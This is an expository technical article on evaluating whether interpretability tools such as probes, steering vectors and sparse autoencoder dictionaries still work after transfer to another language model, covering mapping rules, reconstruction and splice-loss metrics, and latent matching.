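# Measuring whether an interpretability tool has transferred to a new model

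## Which tools are moved between models, and what success could mean

Interpretability research tries to work out, from the numbers inside a neural network, what the network represents and how it arrives at its output. Most of this work now concerns language models, networks that take in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Some of the standard tools read a concept off the model's internal state, some push that state in a chosen direction, and some break it down into simpler parts. Nearly all of them are specific to a single model. A classifier that spots false statements in the internal state of one network will generally produce noise on another, because the two networks store information in different coordinates and often in a different number of dimensions.

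Developers release new models every few months, and building interpretability tools afresh for each one takes labelled data, computation and human attention, so researchers have tried to transfer existing tools instead. The source model is the one a tool was built on, and the target model is the new one. A native tool is a tool of the same kind built directly on the target, and it serves as the standard of comparison. People who report that a transferred tool "still works" have meant quite different things by it.

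### Probes, steering vectors and dictionaries

The tools discussed here all attach to the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and the residual stream is a running vector it keeps for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector that first represents the token) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this vector through a linear projection and adds its result back through another. The vector, written x below, has hundreds of dimensions in small models and thousands in larger ones.

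A probe is a simple classifier on x, usually a single direction w and a constant c:

s = w·x + c

A high score s indicates that the concept is present. A truthfulness probe, for example, should score the end of "What is the capital of Australia? Canberra" above the end of the same question with "Sydney". Researchers find w by collecting x for labelled texts and fitting a classifier, often by logistic regression. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a closed formula instead. They subtract the mean of x over texts without the concept from the mean over texts with it, then multiply the difference by a regularised inverse of the within-class covariance. This reduces the weight on dimensions along which texts of the same class vary widely, since that variation adds noise to the score.

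A steering vector v often starts from the same difference of means, without the correction, and serves the opposite purpose. One adds it to the residual stream while the model runs:

x′ = x + a v

If v is the mean over French text minus the mean over English text, adding it should make the model answer an English prompt in French. Papers set the strength a in different ways. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, scale v to unit length and add a fixed multiple of it. Sadeghi and Becker make the length of the added vector a fixed fraction of the length of x. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, add whatever amount brings the component of x along v up to its average on text in the desired language. A strength that suits one model can be meaningless in another, so only the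 direction transfers and the strength has to be set again in the target model. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker study, the typical length of x is about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

The third tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, its dictionary:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder E has one row for each learned unit, or latent, and the decoder D has one column for each. There are far more latents than dimensions in x, and the function σ sets nearly all of them to zero on any token, for example by keeping only the k largest values. Training brings x̂ closer to x while keeping z sparse. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for something a person can name. Chen and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on the last comma of a list, both in "I bought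 apples, bananas, and pears" and in a sentence about pets.

Row i of E is the direction along which latent i detects its feature, and column i of D is the direction it writes when it fires. Each latent is in effect a probe joined to a steering vector, with the probe's score setting the steering strength. The rules for moving a dictionary are therefore easy to derive from the rules for moving probes and steering vectors.

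### Three routes to a new model

The simplest approach is to apply the tool unchanged, using the same numbers on the target's residual stream. This makes sense only in special cases, such as when the target descends from the source's own weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate the vector and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to put the same information in the same coordinates, even if their vectors have the same length. Two papers test targets that do descend from the source. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) runs dictionaries from base models on the chat models further trained from them, and vice versa. *How Pruning Reshapes Features*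 (2026) applies published dictionaries for Google's Gemma models to copies of those models with up to half their weights pruned.

For models without a common ancestor, researchers learn a map. They run both models on the same text, collect pairs of activations x (source) and y (target), and fit two affine functions, one in each direction:

y ≈ Fx + f

x ≈ Ry + r

F and R are matrices, and f and r are constant offsets. Chen and colleagues call such a function a stitch. It is usually trained to minimize the squared error between the mapped activation and the real one on ordinary text, with no labels for any concept. The map therefore contains no information about truthfulness or French as such, and if a probe still works after transfer, it is because both models encode the concept along directions that the map happens to match up.

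Every later measurement depends on which layers and token positions the researchers pair during fitting. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in the smaller model and pick the layer of the larger one whose activations have the strongest linear relation to it, while Bello and colleagues match layers by relative depth. If a tool fails, the concept may be missing from the target model, or the researchers may have attached the tool to the wrong layer. Pairing positions is trivial within a family of models that share a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), and Chen and colleagues stay within such families. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, work across families and pair activations only at points where the source models' tokenizers all place a boundary.

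Kim and colleagues give each model one pair of adapters, into and out of a shared space, instead of fitting a map for each pair of models. They build probes and a dictionary once in that space. Because the shared part includes small nonlinear networks, no formula can rewrite the tool in the target's own coordinates, so the target's activations have to be mapped into the shared space. A candidate model enters the main study only if a simple linear map from its activations to a reference model's finds the matching text, out of 4,096, more than half the time. Any success in that study is therefore limited to models already known to be linearly alignable.

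The third route is to train the tool further on the target model. Kissane and colleagues took a dictionary they had trained on 800 million tokens for the base version of Mistral-7B and continued its training on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens. Chen and colleagues combine this route with a map, which they use to carry a small model's dictionary into a larger model before starting a new training run from the result. For probes, a partial version of this route keeps the carried latents and refits only the classifier on top of them, using labelled activations from the target.

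If the tool is trained further on the new model, a good score afterwards may come more from that training than from the old tool, and latent 512 may not mean what it meant at the start. The score before further training measures transfer, while the amount of training saved measures how useful the old tool was as a starting point. Chen and colleagues also track how far each decoder direction turns during training, which gives some idea of how much of the original tool survives.

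### The rules for carrying each tool through a map

A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes forward. Suppose the source's activation moves from x to x + v. The mapped activation then moves by

(F(x + v) + f) − (Fx + f) = Fv

The offset f cancels, and the carried vector is Fv. Chen and colleagues use this rule and rescale the result to unit length, as do Sadeghi and Becker. Bello and colleagues use Fv + f, which treats the steering vector as if it were an activation. Under their rule, v and −v no longer map to opposite vectors, because f is added to both. Fv is correct for a displacement, and how much the added f matters depends on how large it is relative to Fv.

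A probe is a function that takes an activation and returns a number. To use it in the target one has to bring the target's activation back to where the probe can score it, and that calls for the reverse map:

w·x ≈ w·(Ry + r) = (Rᵀw)·y + w·r

The carried probe is therefore Rᵀw, the transpose of the target-to-source matrix times the original direction. The constant w·r shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect metrics that depend only on ranking, but it can change whether a monitor with a fixed threshold raises an alarm.

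The two rules differ in the same way as a distance and a slope. When the units change from metres to centimetres, a distance of 2 becomes 200, while a slope of 3 degrees per metre becomes 0.03 degrees per centimetre. The numbers change in opposite directions because a slope is a rate of change per unit of distance.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of using the wrong rule. Suppose the target stores the same two quantities as the source, but the first at ten times the scale. Then F multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and R multiplies it by 0.1. In the source, the probe w and the steering vector v are both (1, 1). Text P has x = (0, 3) and text Q has x = (1, 0), so the probe scores them 3 and 1. In the target, these texts are at (0, 3) and (10, 0), and the correctly carried probe, (0.1, 1), still scores them 3 and 1. Carrying the probe with the steering vector's rule gives (10,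 1), which scores them 3 and 100 and reverses their order. The correct steering vector in the target is (10, 1), which is equivalent to a push of (1, 1) in the source. Carrying it with the probe's rule gives (0.1, 1), which is equivalent to (0.01, 1) in the source, so the push along the first quantity is 100 times too small.

The rules give the same result when the map is a pure rotation, because a rotation's transpose is its inverse. Sadeghi and Becker include such a map (an orthogonal Procrustes map) as a control for that reason. Real maps between models stretch some directions and shrink others, so reusing one vector for both jobs across models is likely to cause problems.

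For a dictionary, Chen and colleagues reason as follows. Bring the target's activation y down to the source, run the original SAE there, and send its output back up. Every step apart from σ is affine, so the whole chain collapses into a new SAE that operates directly on y:

E′ = ER  and  e′ = Er + e

D′ = FD  and  b′ = Fb + f

The probe rule transforms each encoder row, and the steering rule transforms each decoder column. The biases absorb the offsets. The formula assumes that the dictionary receives raw activations. Some published dictionaries for GPT-2 normalise x first, and Chen and colleagues trained their own for GPT-2 because the collapse does not extend easily to normalised inputs.

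The rank of the matrices E′ and D′ cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the source model's residual stream. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584. However good the maps are, a dictionary moved from the smaller model to the larger one cannot detect differences along at least 1,280 of the target's dimensions, and it can add only a constant there. Further training can lift this limit because it can move the encoder and decoder out of the subspace in which they start.

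How well the two maps undo each other also matters. Take a latent whose encoder direction is w and whose decoder direction is v. In the source, the latent's output raises its own encoder reading by w·v. In the target, the increase is (Rᵀw)·(Fv) = w·(RFv), which equals w·v only if R reverses F. Chen and colleagues train the two maps together with a penalty that pushes each towards being the inverse of the other. Sadeghi and Becker fit each map separately by ridge regression, which does not enforce this, though it matters less for them because they evaluate probes and steering vectors one at a time.

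### Four claims behind "it transferred"

Success can mean, first, that the tool still reconstructs, which applies only to dictionaries. The target model's activations must lie close to sums of a few directions from the transferred dictionary. This tests the dictionary as a whole and doesn't show whether any particular latent has kept its meaning, because a different mixture of latents may produce an equally good sum.

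A different claim, which only sounds stronger, is that the tool still detects its concept in the target. For example, the carried probe separates true from false answers, or the carried latent fires on the same commas. This shows that the concept can be read from the target's activations along that direction, but not that the target uses the direction for anything. The probe would score just as well if the later layers ignored the direction.

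Researchers who steer with a tool claim that it still changes behaviour in the new model. Their evidence is better in one respect, because they intervene on the model and observe the effect on its output. But almost any large enough intervention will change what a model writes, so the claim needs a limit on how much the intervention disturbs unrelated text. A change in behaviour also doesn't show how the tool caused it. For example, a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests might act on the model's recognition that a request is harmful, or on a later step that turns this recognition into a refusal. The refusal rate drops in both cases, so an auditor can't determine from it which step the vector controls.

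The most demanding claim is that the tool picks out the same step in the model's computation, or in other words that it keeps its causal role. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) offers a useful way to see what this involves. To a first approximation, removing a latent changes the model's output by

−z J d

where z is the latent's activation on the text, d is its decoder direction, and J (the Jacobian) describes how the output responds to small changes in the residual stream at that point. The analysis there compares two dictionaries at the same location in one model, so J is common to both. Between models it is not. Good maps can preserve when a latent fires and where it writes, and the target's later layers may still respond in another way, because J belongs to the target and no map from the source touches it.

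From here on, a claim of functional transfer means that the tool detects the same thing in the target model as in the original and acts on the same computation there, with the strength given as a number. The common metrics provide better evidence for some parts of this claim than for others.

| Yardstick | What one computes | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (fraction of variance unexplained, FVU) | Squared error of the dictionary's output, divided by the variance of the target's activations; 0 is perfect | Still reconstructs |
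| Loss recovered | Share of the prediction loss from deleting an activation that one regains by inserting the dictionary's output | Still reconstructs, as far as next-token prediction depends on it |
| Activation agreement | How closely a latent's firing in the target follows its firing in the source on the same text | Still detects |
| Probe accuracy (AUROC) | Probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance | Still detects |
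| Steering strength | Change in a behavioural measure at a fixed side effect | Still changes behaviour |
| Causal effect of interventions | Change in later computation and output when one removes, inserts or alters the feature in each model | Same step in the computation |

The side effect in the fifth row is how much the intervention changes the model's predictions on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker measure it as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the intervention on neutral sentences. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

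The table omits the cosine similarity between two decoder directions, a popular measure that can be computed from the weights alone, because it addresses none of the four claims by itself. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains that, for features at different depths of one model, a high cosine shows that two features write in similar directions, but not that they are active on the same tokens or that one has any effect on the other. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that, for two dictionaries at one location, decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly.

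Other measures fall between a claim about activations and a claim about causal role. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer*, a study of base and fine-tuned models, compares both a feature's activations and its effects on the logits, the scores from which the model picks its next token, across models. Chen and colleagues combine the two into one number. For each latent, they multiply its activation by the weight its decoder direction gives directly to the actual next token, then correlate this product across the two models. This is closer to measuring causal role than activation agreement alone, but it covers only the latent's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

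Raw scores on different measures are hard to compare, so it helps to state each one relative to the native tool's score. The retention ratio divides the carried tool's score by the native tool's, after subtracting from each the score of a tool that does nothing. For probes, Sadeghi and Becker subtract one half from both AUROCs, so a carried probe at 0.86 against a native probe at 0.95 has a retention ratio of 0.36/0.45, or 80 percent. For steering, the floor is the unsteered model, and the ratio is the carried tool's effect divided by the native tool's at the same side effect. The ratio doesn't show how good the native tool was. If a carried probe and a native probe both score 0.55, the ratio is 1, but neither would be much use to an auditor, so the native score should be reported with the ratio.

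## Reconstruction error and downstream loss when a dictionary is spliced into another model

The easiest of the four claims to test is that a transferred dictionary still reconstructs the new model's activations, because the test needs only ordinary text, with no labeling or interpretation of latents. Researchers either compare the dictionary's output with the activations directly, or replace the activations with that output and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

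### Error in the activations

Write ŷ for the dictionary's reconstruction of the target's activation y. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖y − ŷ‖² over many tokens. Its units are the model's own, which makes it useless for comparing models whose activations differ in length by a factor of thousands. Dividing by the variance of the activations removes the units:

FVU = mean ‖y − ŷ‖² / mean ‖y − μ‖²

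Here μ is the average activation. A dictionary that returned μ for every token would have an FVU of 1, so an FVU above 1 is worse than always returning the mean. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU. *Aligned Training* (2026) defines it this way.

These numbers mean little without L0, the average number of latents active per token, because the error falls as more latents fire. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. They also note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a latent for every possible activation, but would be uninteresting. L0 is harder to control after transfer because it drifts when the activations change, unless the dictionary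 keeps a fixed number of latents per token.

"Explained variance" can also refer to more than one formula. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, list two versions from the same evaluation suite, a current one and a "legacy" one that they describe as incorrect. For the same dictionary and activations, the current formula gives 0.867 and the legacy one 0.734. That gap is larger than the drop in explained variance from many transfers, so comparing the metric across papers is risky.

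FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may not reflect how much the model uses that direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first has a variance of 99, but the later layers ignore it. The second has a variance of 1 and contains everything the model needs to predict the next token. A dictionary that copies the first coordinate and drops the second has an FVU of 0.01 but ruins the model's predictions, while one that does the reverse has an FVU of 0.99 and leaves them unchanged.

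### The splice

The remedy is to let the rest of the model judge the error. One first runs the target model on some text as usual and records its cross-entropy loss H. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. Then one runs the model again on the same text up to the chosen layer, passes the activation at each token through the dictionary, puts ŷ where y was, and lets the remaining layers finish the run. This gives a second loss, H*. A third run with the activation set to zero gives H₀, the loss under zero ablation. From these come two scores:

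added loss = H* − H

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

Added loss is also called splice cost, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A small error ε in the activation changes the output by roughly Jε, where J is the Jacobian of the target model's output with respect to that activation, so an error affects added loss only as far as the later layers respond to it.

Kissane and colleagues ran this test on Mistral-7B and its chat version, at the middle of the network, on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. Each model had its own dictionary of about 131,000 latents. The chat model's clean loss is 1.70. With the base model's dictionary spliced in it rises to 1.80, and with the native dictionary to 1.78. Zero ablation gives 10.37. For the transferred dictionary, then:

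loss recovered = (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57 / 8.67 = 98.85%

The native dictionary recovers 99.01%, almost the same as the transferred dictionary. But the transferred dictionary explains less of the variance (60.9% against 69.2%) and uses more latents (an L0 of 126 against 101).

In the opposite direction, the percentage of loss recovered understates the gap between the dictionaries. In the base model, the chat dictionary recovers 96.82% of the loss and the native one recovers 98.71%, a difference of under two points. But the chat dictionary adds 0.28 nats to the clean loss of 1.51, more than twice the 0.12 nats the native one adds.

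### Why zero ablation flattens the differences

The value 10.37 is ln 32,000, the loss of a model that gives each of the 32,000 tokens in Mistral-7B's vocabulary the same probability. The layers of Mistral-7B add no constant offsets, so if every token's vector is zero at layer 16, it is still zero at the end and the output is a uniform guess. Loss recovered is therefore measured from a baseline that gives a common word like "the" the same probability as a rare one.

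The baseline's loss is 8.67 nats higher than the working chat model's, so each 0.01 nats of added loss lowers the score by only about 0.12 percentage points. A dictionary that added half a nat would still score 94%, although it would multiply the model's perplexity by 1.65. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If the baseline were instead a model only two nats worse than the clean one, the added losses of 0.28 and 0.12 would give scores of 86% and 94%, a gap of 8 points instead of about 2.

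Gao and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that ablating the residual stream does so much harm that a dictionary can score well even if it explains the model's behaviour very poorly. Kissane and colleagues also concede the point and describe the baseline as very unrealistic.

Zero ablation causes the opposite problem outside the residual stream. Gupte and colleagues also spliced dictionaries into the output of a single attention layer, where zeroing the activation raises the loss only from 3.125 to 3.172. Most of their losses come in steps of 1/64, presumably because the computation ran in low precision, so only three steps separate a score of 0 from a score of 1. Two of their dictionaries score 1.000 and another scores 0.667, a difference of one rounding step.

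### Scales that keep the gap visible

The simplest fix is to drop the zero-ablation baseline and divide the transferred dictionary's added loss by the native dictionary's. A ratio of 1 means the two dictionaries add the same loss, and 2 means the transferred one adds twice as much. The next table gives this ratio for all six transfers that Kissane and colleagues report, with the native dictionary's figures in brackets. The ratios are approximate because the published losses have only two decimals.

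| Target model | Dictionary from | Loss recovered | Explained variance | Added loss (nats) | Ratio of added losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B chat | base | 98.85% (99.01%) | 60.9% (69.2%) | 0.10 (0.08) | about 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B base | chat | 96.82% (98.71%) | 52.6% (68.1%) | 0.28 (0.12) | about 2.4 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | base | 97.64% (95.75%) | 59.2% (76.1%) | 0.24 (0.43) | about 0.6 |
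| Qwen1.5-0.5B base | chat | 96.47% (96.58%) | 69.9% (74.4%) | 0.38 (0.36) | about 1.05 |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | base | 25.32% (99.40%) | −1,499% (79.1%) | 6.99 (0.06) | about 120 |
| Gemma v1 2B base | chat | −832% (95.63%) | −266,213% (77.6%) | 96.19 (0.45) | about 210 |

The Qwen chat row is unusual because the transferred dictionary explains 17 percentage points less of the variance than the native one but adds only about half as much loss. The smaller loss increase is limited evidence for transfer because the native dictionary adds 0.43 nats, which makes it a weak baseline.

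Improvements and errors can also cancel in added loss. The splice may make the actual next token more likely in one place and less likely in another, leaving the average almost unchanged. Kissane and colleagues found an extreme case when they spliced dictionaries only into the user's part of a chat. The native dictionary lowered Mistral's loss there, so it "recovered" 100.9%. The base dictionary left the loss unchanged to two decimals, although it explained only 52.3% of the variance. They warn that these figures are difficult to interpret because instruction training does not teach a model to predict the user's words.

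KL divergence avoids this problem because it compares the whole predicted distribution before and after the splice:

KL = mean over tokens of Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability the unmodified model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability it gives with the dictionary in place. The sum runs over the entire vocabulary and is never negative, so any change in the predictions makes it positive, even a change that improves them. This suits somebody who wants to study the model as it is. But KL is averaged over text, so a dictionary that has lost one rare feature can still have a very low KL.

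Losses in nats are hard to judge for people who don't work with language models every day. Gao and colleagues propose converting the spliced loss into the amount of pretraining compute that would produce a model with the same loss. This requires a curve of loss against training compute for models of the same kind, which shows the compute at which loss equals H*. They did this for their largest dictionary, which has 16 million latents and reconstructs activations of GPT-4. The dictionary scores 98.2% on the zero-ablation scale, but with it spliced in, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

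Few outsiders have such a curve for the model they are studying. If the developer has published several sizes of the model, they can get a rough substitute by comparing the spliced loss with the clean losses of the smaller ones.

### Gemma and the outlier tokens

The results in the table's two Gemma rows are much worse than the rest. With the chat model's dictionary in the base model, an average of 6,928 latents fire on each token, compared with 39 for the native dictionary, and the loss reaches 98.30, far above that of a uniform guess. A model can do worse than guessing uniformly if it is confident and wrong. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions, which differ more than is usual for fine-tuned models. So a dictionary may not work unchanged in another model, even when both descend from the same weights.

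The same split between model families appears after further training on narrower material. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* covers a Mistral-7B trained further on mathematics problems and a Gemma 2B trained further on Python code. The Mistral dictionary adds 0.16 nats of loss in the mathematics model and 0.15 in its base model. The Gemma dictionary adds 4.21 in the Python model and 0.51 in its base model, and its explained variance falls from 0.97 to −10.27. The baseline in each case is the same dictionary in its source model, so these results measure how far performance fell but not how well a native dictionary would have performed.

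The same work suggests low cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations on the same tokens as a warning sign of poor transfer. The average similarity is 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. Two pairs are weak evidence, but the check takes minutes and needs no dictionary. All of these measurements used the kind of text the dictionaries were trained on, not the mathematics or code that the new models were made for.

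Even the good Mistral and Qwen results depend on excluding a few tokens whose activations have far larger norms than the rest, and transferred dictionaries fail badly on these tokens. They make up between 0.05% and 0.22% of tokens in Kissane and colleagues' models. Most are beginning-of-sequence tokens, and in Mistral many of the others are newlines. Later tokens attend to these positions, so an error there can affect the rest of the text.

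When the outlier tokens are included, the base dictionary's mean squared error on Mistral chat rises from 1,327 to 724,350, and its added loss rises from 0.10 to 0.14. On Qwen chat, the base dictionary's added loss rises from 0.24 to 0.70, so it does clearly worse than the native dictionary, which it had surprisingly outperformed without the outliers. The native dictionaries' scores barely change, because their training data included such tokens.

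Mistral's explained variance falls only to 32.2% in this test, which is odd given the size of the error. On the same tokens, the native dictionary has an error of 1,054 and leaves 30.6% of the variance unexplained. If both percentages had the same denominator, an error 687 times larger would leave 687 times as much variance unexplained, but the reported share is only about twice as large. The percentages are therefore probably averages of per-token ratios, which greatly reduces the weight of a few huge errors.

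Further training on the chat model's activations mostly repaired this, and for Qwen, 2.5 million tokens were enough. After that training, the Mistral dictionary adds 0.11 nats to the loss with all tokens included, compared with 0.08 for the native one. For the dictionaries before that training, the figures that include outliers reflect their actual performance, and anyone who filters them out should report both sets of figures.

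### Dictionaries carried through a map

When two models don't share weights, the map between their activations adds its own error. Chen and colleagues measured this error before transferring any dictionary. They ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activation into the other, and ran the second model's remaining layers to get a prediction. The hybrid of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium has a loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model's 3.07 and worse than the medium model's 2.77. The hybrid that starts in Gemma-2-2B and finishes in Gemma-2-9B has a loss of 3.28, much worse than the 2.52 and 2.36 of the two models alone.

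A different run bears more directly on dictionaries. It takes the larger model's activation, maps it down to the smaller model and straight back up, and continues in the larger one. No dictionary is involved, so the added loss is the price of the round trip alone. In the notation used for the maps earlier, the error of a transferred dictionary splits exactly into two parts:

y − ŷ = [y − F(Ry + r) − f] + F[(Ry + r) − SAE(Ry + r)]

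The first bracket is the round-trip error, which would remain even if the source dictionary were perfect. The second is the source dictionary's error on the mapped activation, mapped back to the target model.

The table below compares the two sets of measurements by Chen and colleagues. Added losses are in nats, and the dictionaries had no further training.

| Source → target | FVU in source | FVU in target | Added loss in source | Added loss in target | Added loss of round trip alone |
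|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

For the Gemma pair, the round trip (0.30) and the dictionary's ordinary error in its own model (0.50) add up to nearly all of the 0.85 increase in loss. Losses need not add like this, and in the other two pairs the sum is far from the total. In GPT-2 the two parts sum to 0.12, but the transferred dictionary adds 0.96. So most of the increase there comes from inserting the dictionary into the round trip, either because it reconstructs mapped activations poorly or because its errors do more damage in the target model than in the source model. The published figures don't separate these explanations, but running the source dictionary on mapped activations inside the source model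 would.

Chen and colleagues describe these dictionaries as better than random ones but certainly worse than fully trained ones. Gemma-2-9B with the transferred dictionary has a loss of about 2.36 + 0.85 = 3.21, while the untouched Gemma-2-2B has a loss of 2.52. In the other pairs too, the larger model running on the transferred dictionary predicts text less well than the small model the dictionary came from. On the compute scale of Gao and colleagues, the splice removes more than the larger model's entire advantage over the smaller one.

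Their appendix compares each transferred dictionary with the source dictionary in the source model, so it gives no native baseline for the target model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* provides a rough one, reporting the added loss of ordinary native dictionaries in nine models, from 0.080 nats in Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 in Pythia-6.9B. The transferred dictionary's added loss of 0.85 nats in Gemma-2-9B would be about ten times the native figure. But the two papers' set-ups differ considerably. For native dictionaries in Gemma-2-2B, one reports 0.089 nats and the other 0.50. The true ratio for the transfer to Gemma-2-9B could therefore be anywhere between about 2 and 10, and determining it would require a native dictionary of the same width and L0 at the same layer.

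### Dictionaries on pruned models

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that the model takes fewer resources to run. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. The Wanda method multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports that Google's published dictionary for Gemma 3 1B has an FVU of 0.011 on the original model and only 0.024 on a copy with half its weights removed by Wanda. L0 barely changes, from 11.4 to 11.0. Magnitude pruning at the same sparsity gives an FVU of 0.077 and an L0 of 4.5. The paper therefore recommends reusing existing dictionaries without retraining after Wanda pruning, at least up to moderate sparsity.

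The perplexities in the same paper make that hard to accept for Gemma 3. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the original model has a perplexity of 64 and the half-pruned copy has a perplexity of 34,020. In nats, the loss rises from about 4.2 to 10.4, while a uniform guess over Gemma 3's vocabulary would give about 12.5. The dictionary therefore reconstructs almost perfectly the activations of a model that can barely predict text. FVU also ranks the pruning methods in the wrong order at 30% sparsity, where Wanda has the lower FVU (0.016 against 0.024) but a much higher perplexity (822 against 333).

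A likely explanation is that a few very large directions account for most of the variance in Gemma 3's activations, so a dictionary can capture nearly all of it with eleven latents. Results from the same researchers' own dictionaries suggest this too. They rescaled every dimension to equal variance before training, and the FVU on the unpruned model was 0.367 with 64 active latents. A single direction can also strongly affect the added loss from native dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that letting the direction of greatest variance bypass the dictionary and restoring it afterwards cuts the added loss by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 1% in Pythia-70M.

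These FVU figures for the transferred dictionaries come without splice results. Gupte and colleagues did run a splice test, on Gemma-2-2B with half its weights removed by Wanda. This model is far less degraded, with a clean loss of 3.125. They compared the original dictionary with one they trained from scratch on the pruned model. In the residual stream, the new dictionary explains slightly more variance (0.883 against 0.867), but it adds 0.172 nats to the loss, compared with 0.109 for the original, and its KL divergence is almost twice as large (0.219 against 0.114). Setting a quarter of the original dictionary's weights to zero did not hurt its performance, with a KL of 0.112.

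The old dictionary adds about 0.6 times as much loss as the new one, but this doesn't show that transfer beats training on the target, because the new dictionary's training went wrong. It uses 4,659 latents per token, compared with 82 for the old one. That is about twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so the new dictionary isn't sparse in any useful sense. The experiment does show that a published dictionary, at its usual sparsity, still adds only about 0.11 nats of loss after half the model's weights are removed.

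## Whether each dictionary latent keeps its meaning

People usually use a dictionary's latents individually. An auditor who has labelled latent 512 "last comma of a list" in the source model wants to know whether latent 512 of the transferred dictionary still responds to such commas in the target model. A low added loss doesn't show this, because the splice tests only the sum of all the active latents.

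If a researcher carries a dictionary to the target model through a map or trains it further there, each latent's obvious counterpart is the one with the same number. A native dictionary, trained from scratch on the target, numbers its latents arbitrarily, so before comparing meanings the researcher has to find each latent's counterpart, usually the most similar latent by some measure. That measure then determines both which latents form pairs and how good the pairs appear.

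### Five ways to compare two latents

Researchers compare latents by their decoder directions, the tokens they fire on, the explanations people or language models have written for them, how well they pick out labelled concepts, and how removing them changes the output.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* gives formulas for directions, firing and output effects, all for two dictionaries at the same place in one model. Let latent j belong to one dictionary and latent k to the other. Their decoder directions dⱼ and dₖ have unit length, and their activations on a token are zⱼ and zₖ. Write G for the rest of the model, from the activation x to the logits, and Δⱼ for the change in the logits when one removes latent j's contribution:

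Δⱼ = G(x − zⱼdⱼ) − G(x)

The similarities are then

decoder similarity = dⱼ · dₖ

activation similarity = mean(zⱼzₖ) / √( mean(zⱼ²) · mean(zₖ²) )

causal similarity = mean(Δⱼ · Δₖ) / √( mean‖Δⱼ‖² · mean‖Δₖ‖² )

where the means run over the tokens of some evaluation text. All three are cosines. Activation similarity lies between 0 and 1 because activations are never negative, while the other two can go down to −1.

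Comparing latents across two models by decoder similarity requires a map F, because one must convert dⱼ to Fdⱼ before comparing it with a direction in the target model. Activation similarity requires only that both models run on the same tokens. Causal similarity requires the models to have the same vocabulary, so that the two changes in the logits have the same coordinates.

Activation similarity does not subtract the mean, which matters for latents that are active on most tokens. If two such latents vary independently, each with a mean activation of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, their activation similarity is 9/10 = 0.9, while their Pearson correlation, which subtracts the mean, is 0. For latents that fire on one token in a thousand, the two measures are nearly equal.

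A pair can also score badly when the second dictionary has lost nothing. Suppose one latent fires on all words for family members, and the other dictionary divides the same words between two latents, each with half of the total squared activation. The first latent's activation similarity with either of them is √0.5, or 0.71. With ten equal parts, it falls to 0.32. To handle such splits, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* uses optimal transport. It measures each latent's share of its dictionary's total squared activation, then distributes that share over the other dictionary's latents to minimize total dissimilarity, with a small penalty that smooths the result.

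People usually explain a latent by showing a language model the texts on which the latent fires most strongly and asking what they have in common. In each of two dictionaries for a tiny model trained on children's stories, one latent has "mom", "dad" and "my" among its top tokens, so an explanation written from those tokens would probably be the same for both latents. However, 98.75% of the first latent's share goes to the second, but that amount is only 54.76% of the second latent's share. Two latents could therefore have the same explanation even if one does a good deal that the other doesn't.

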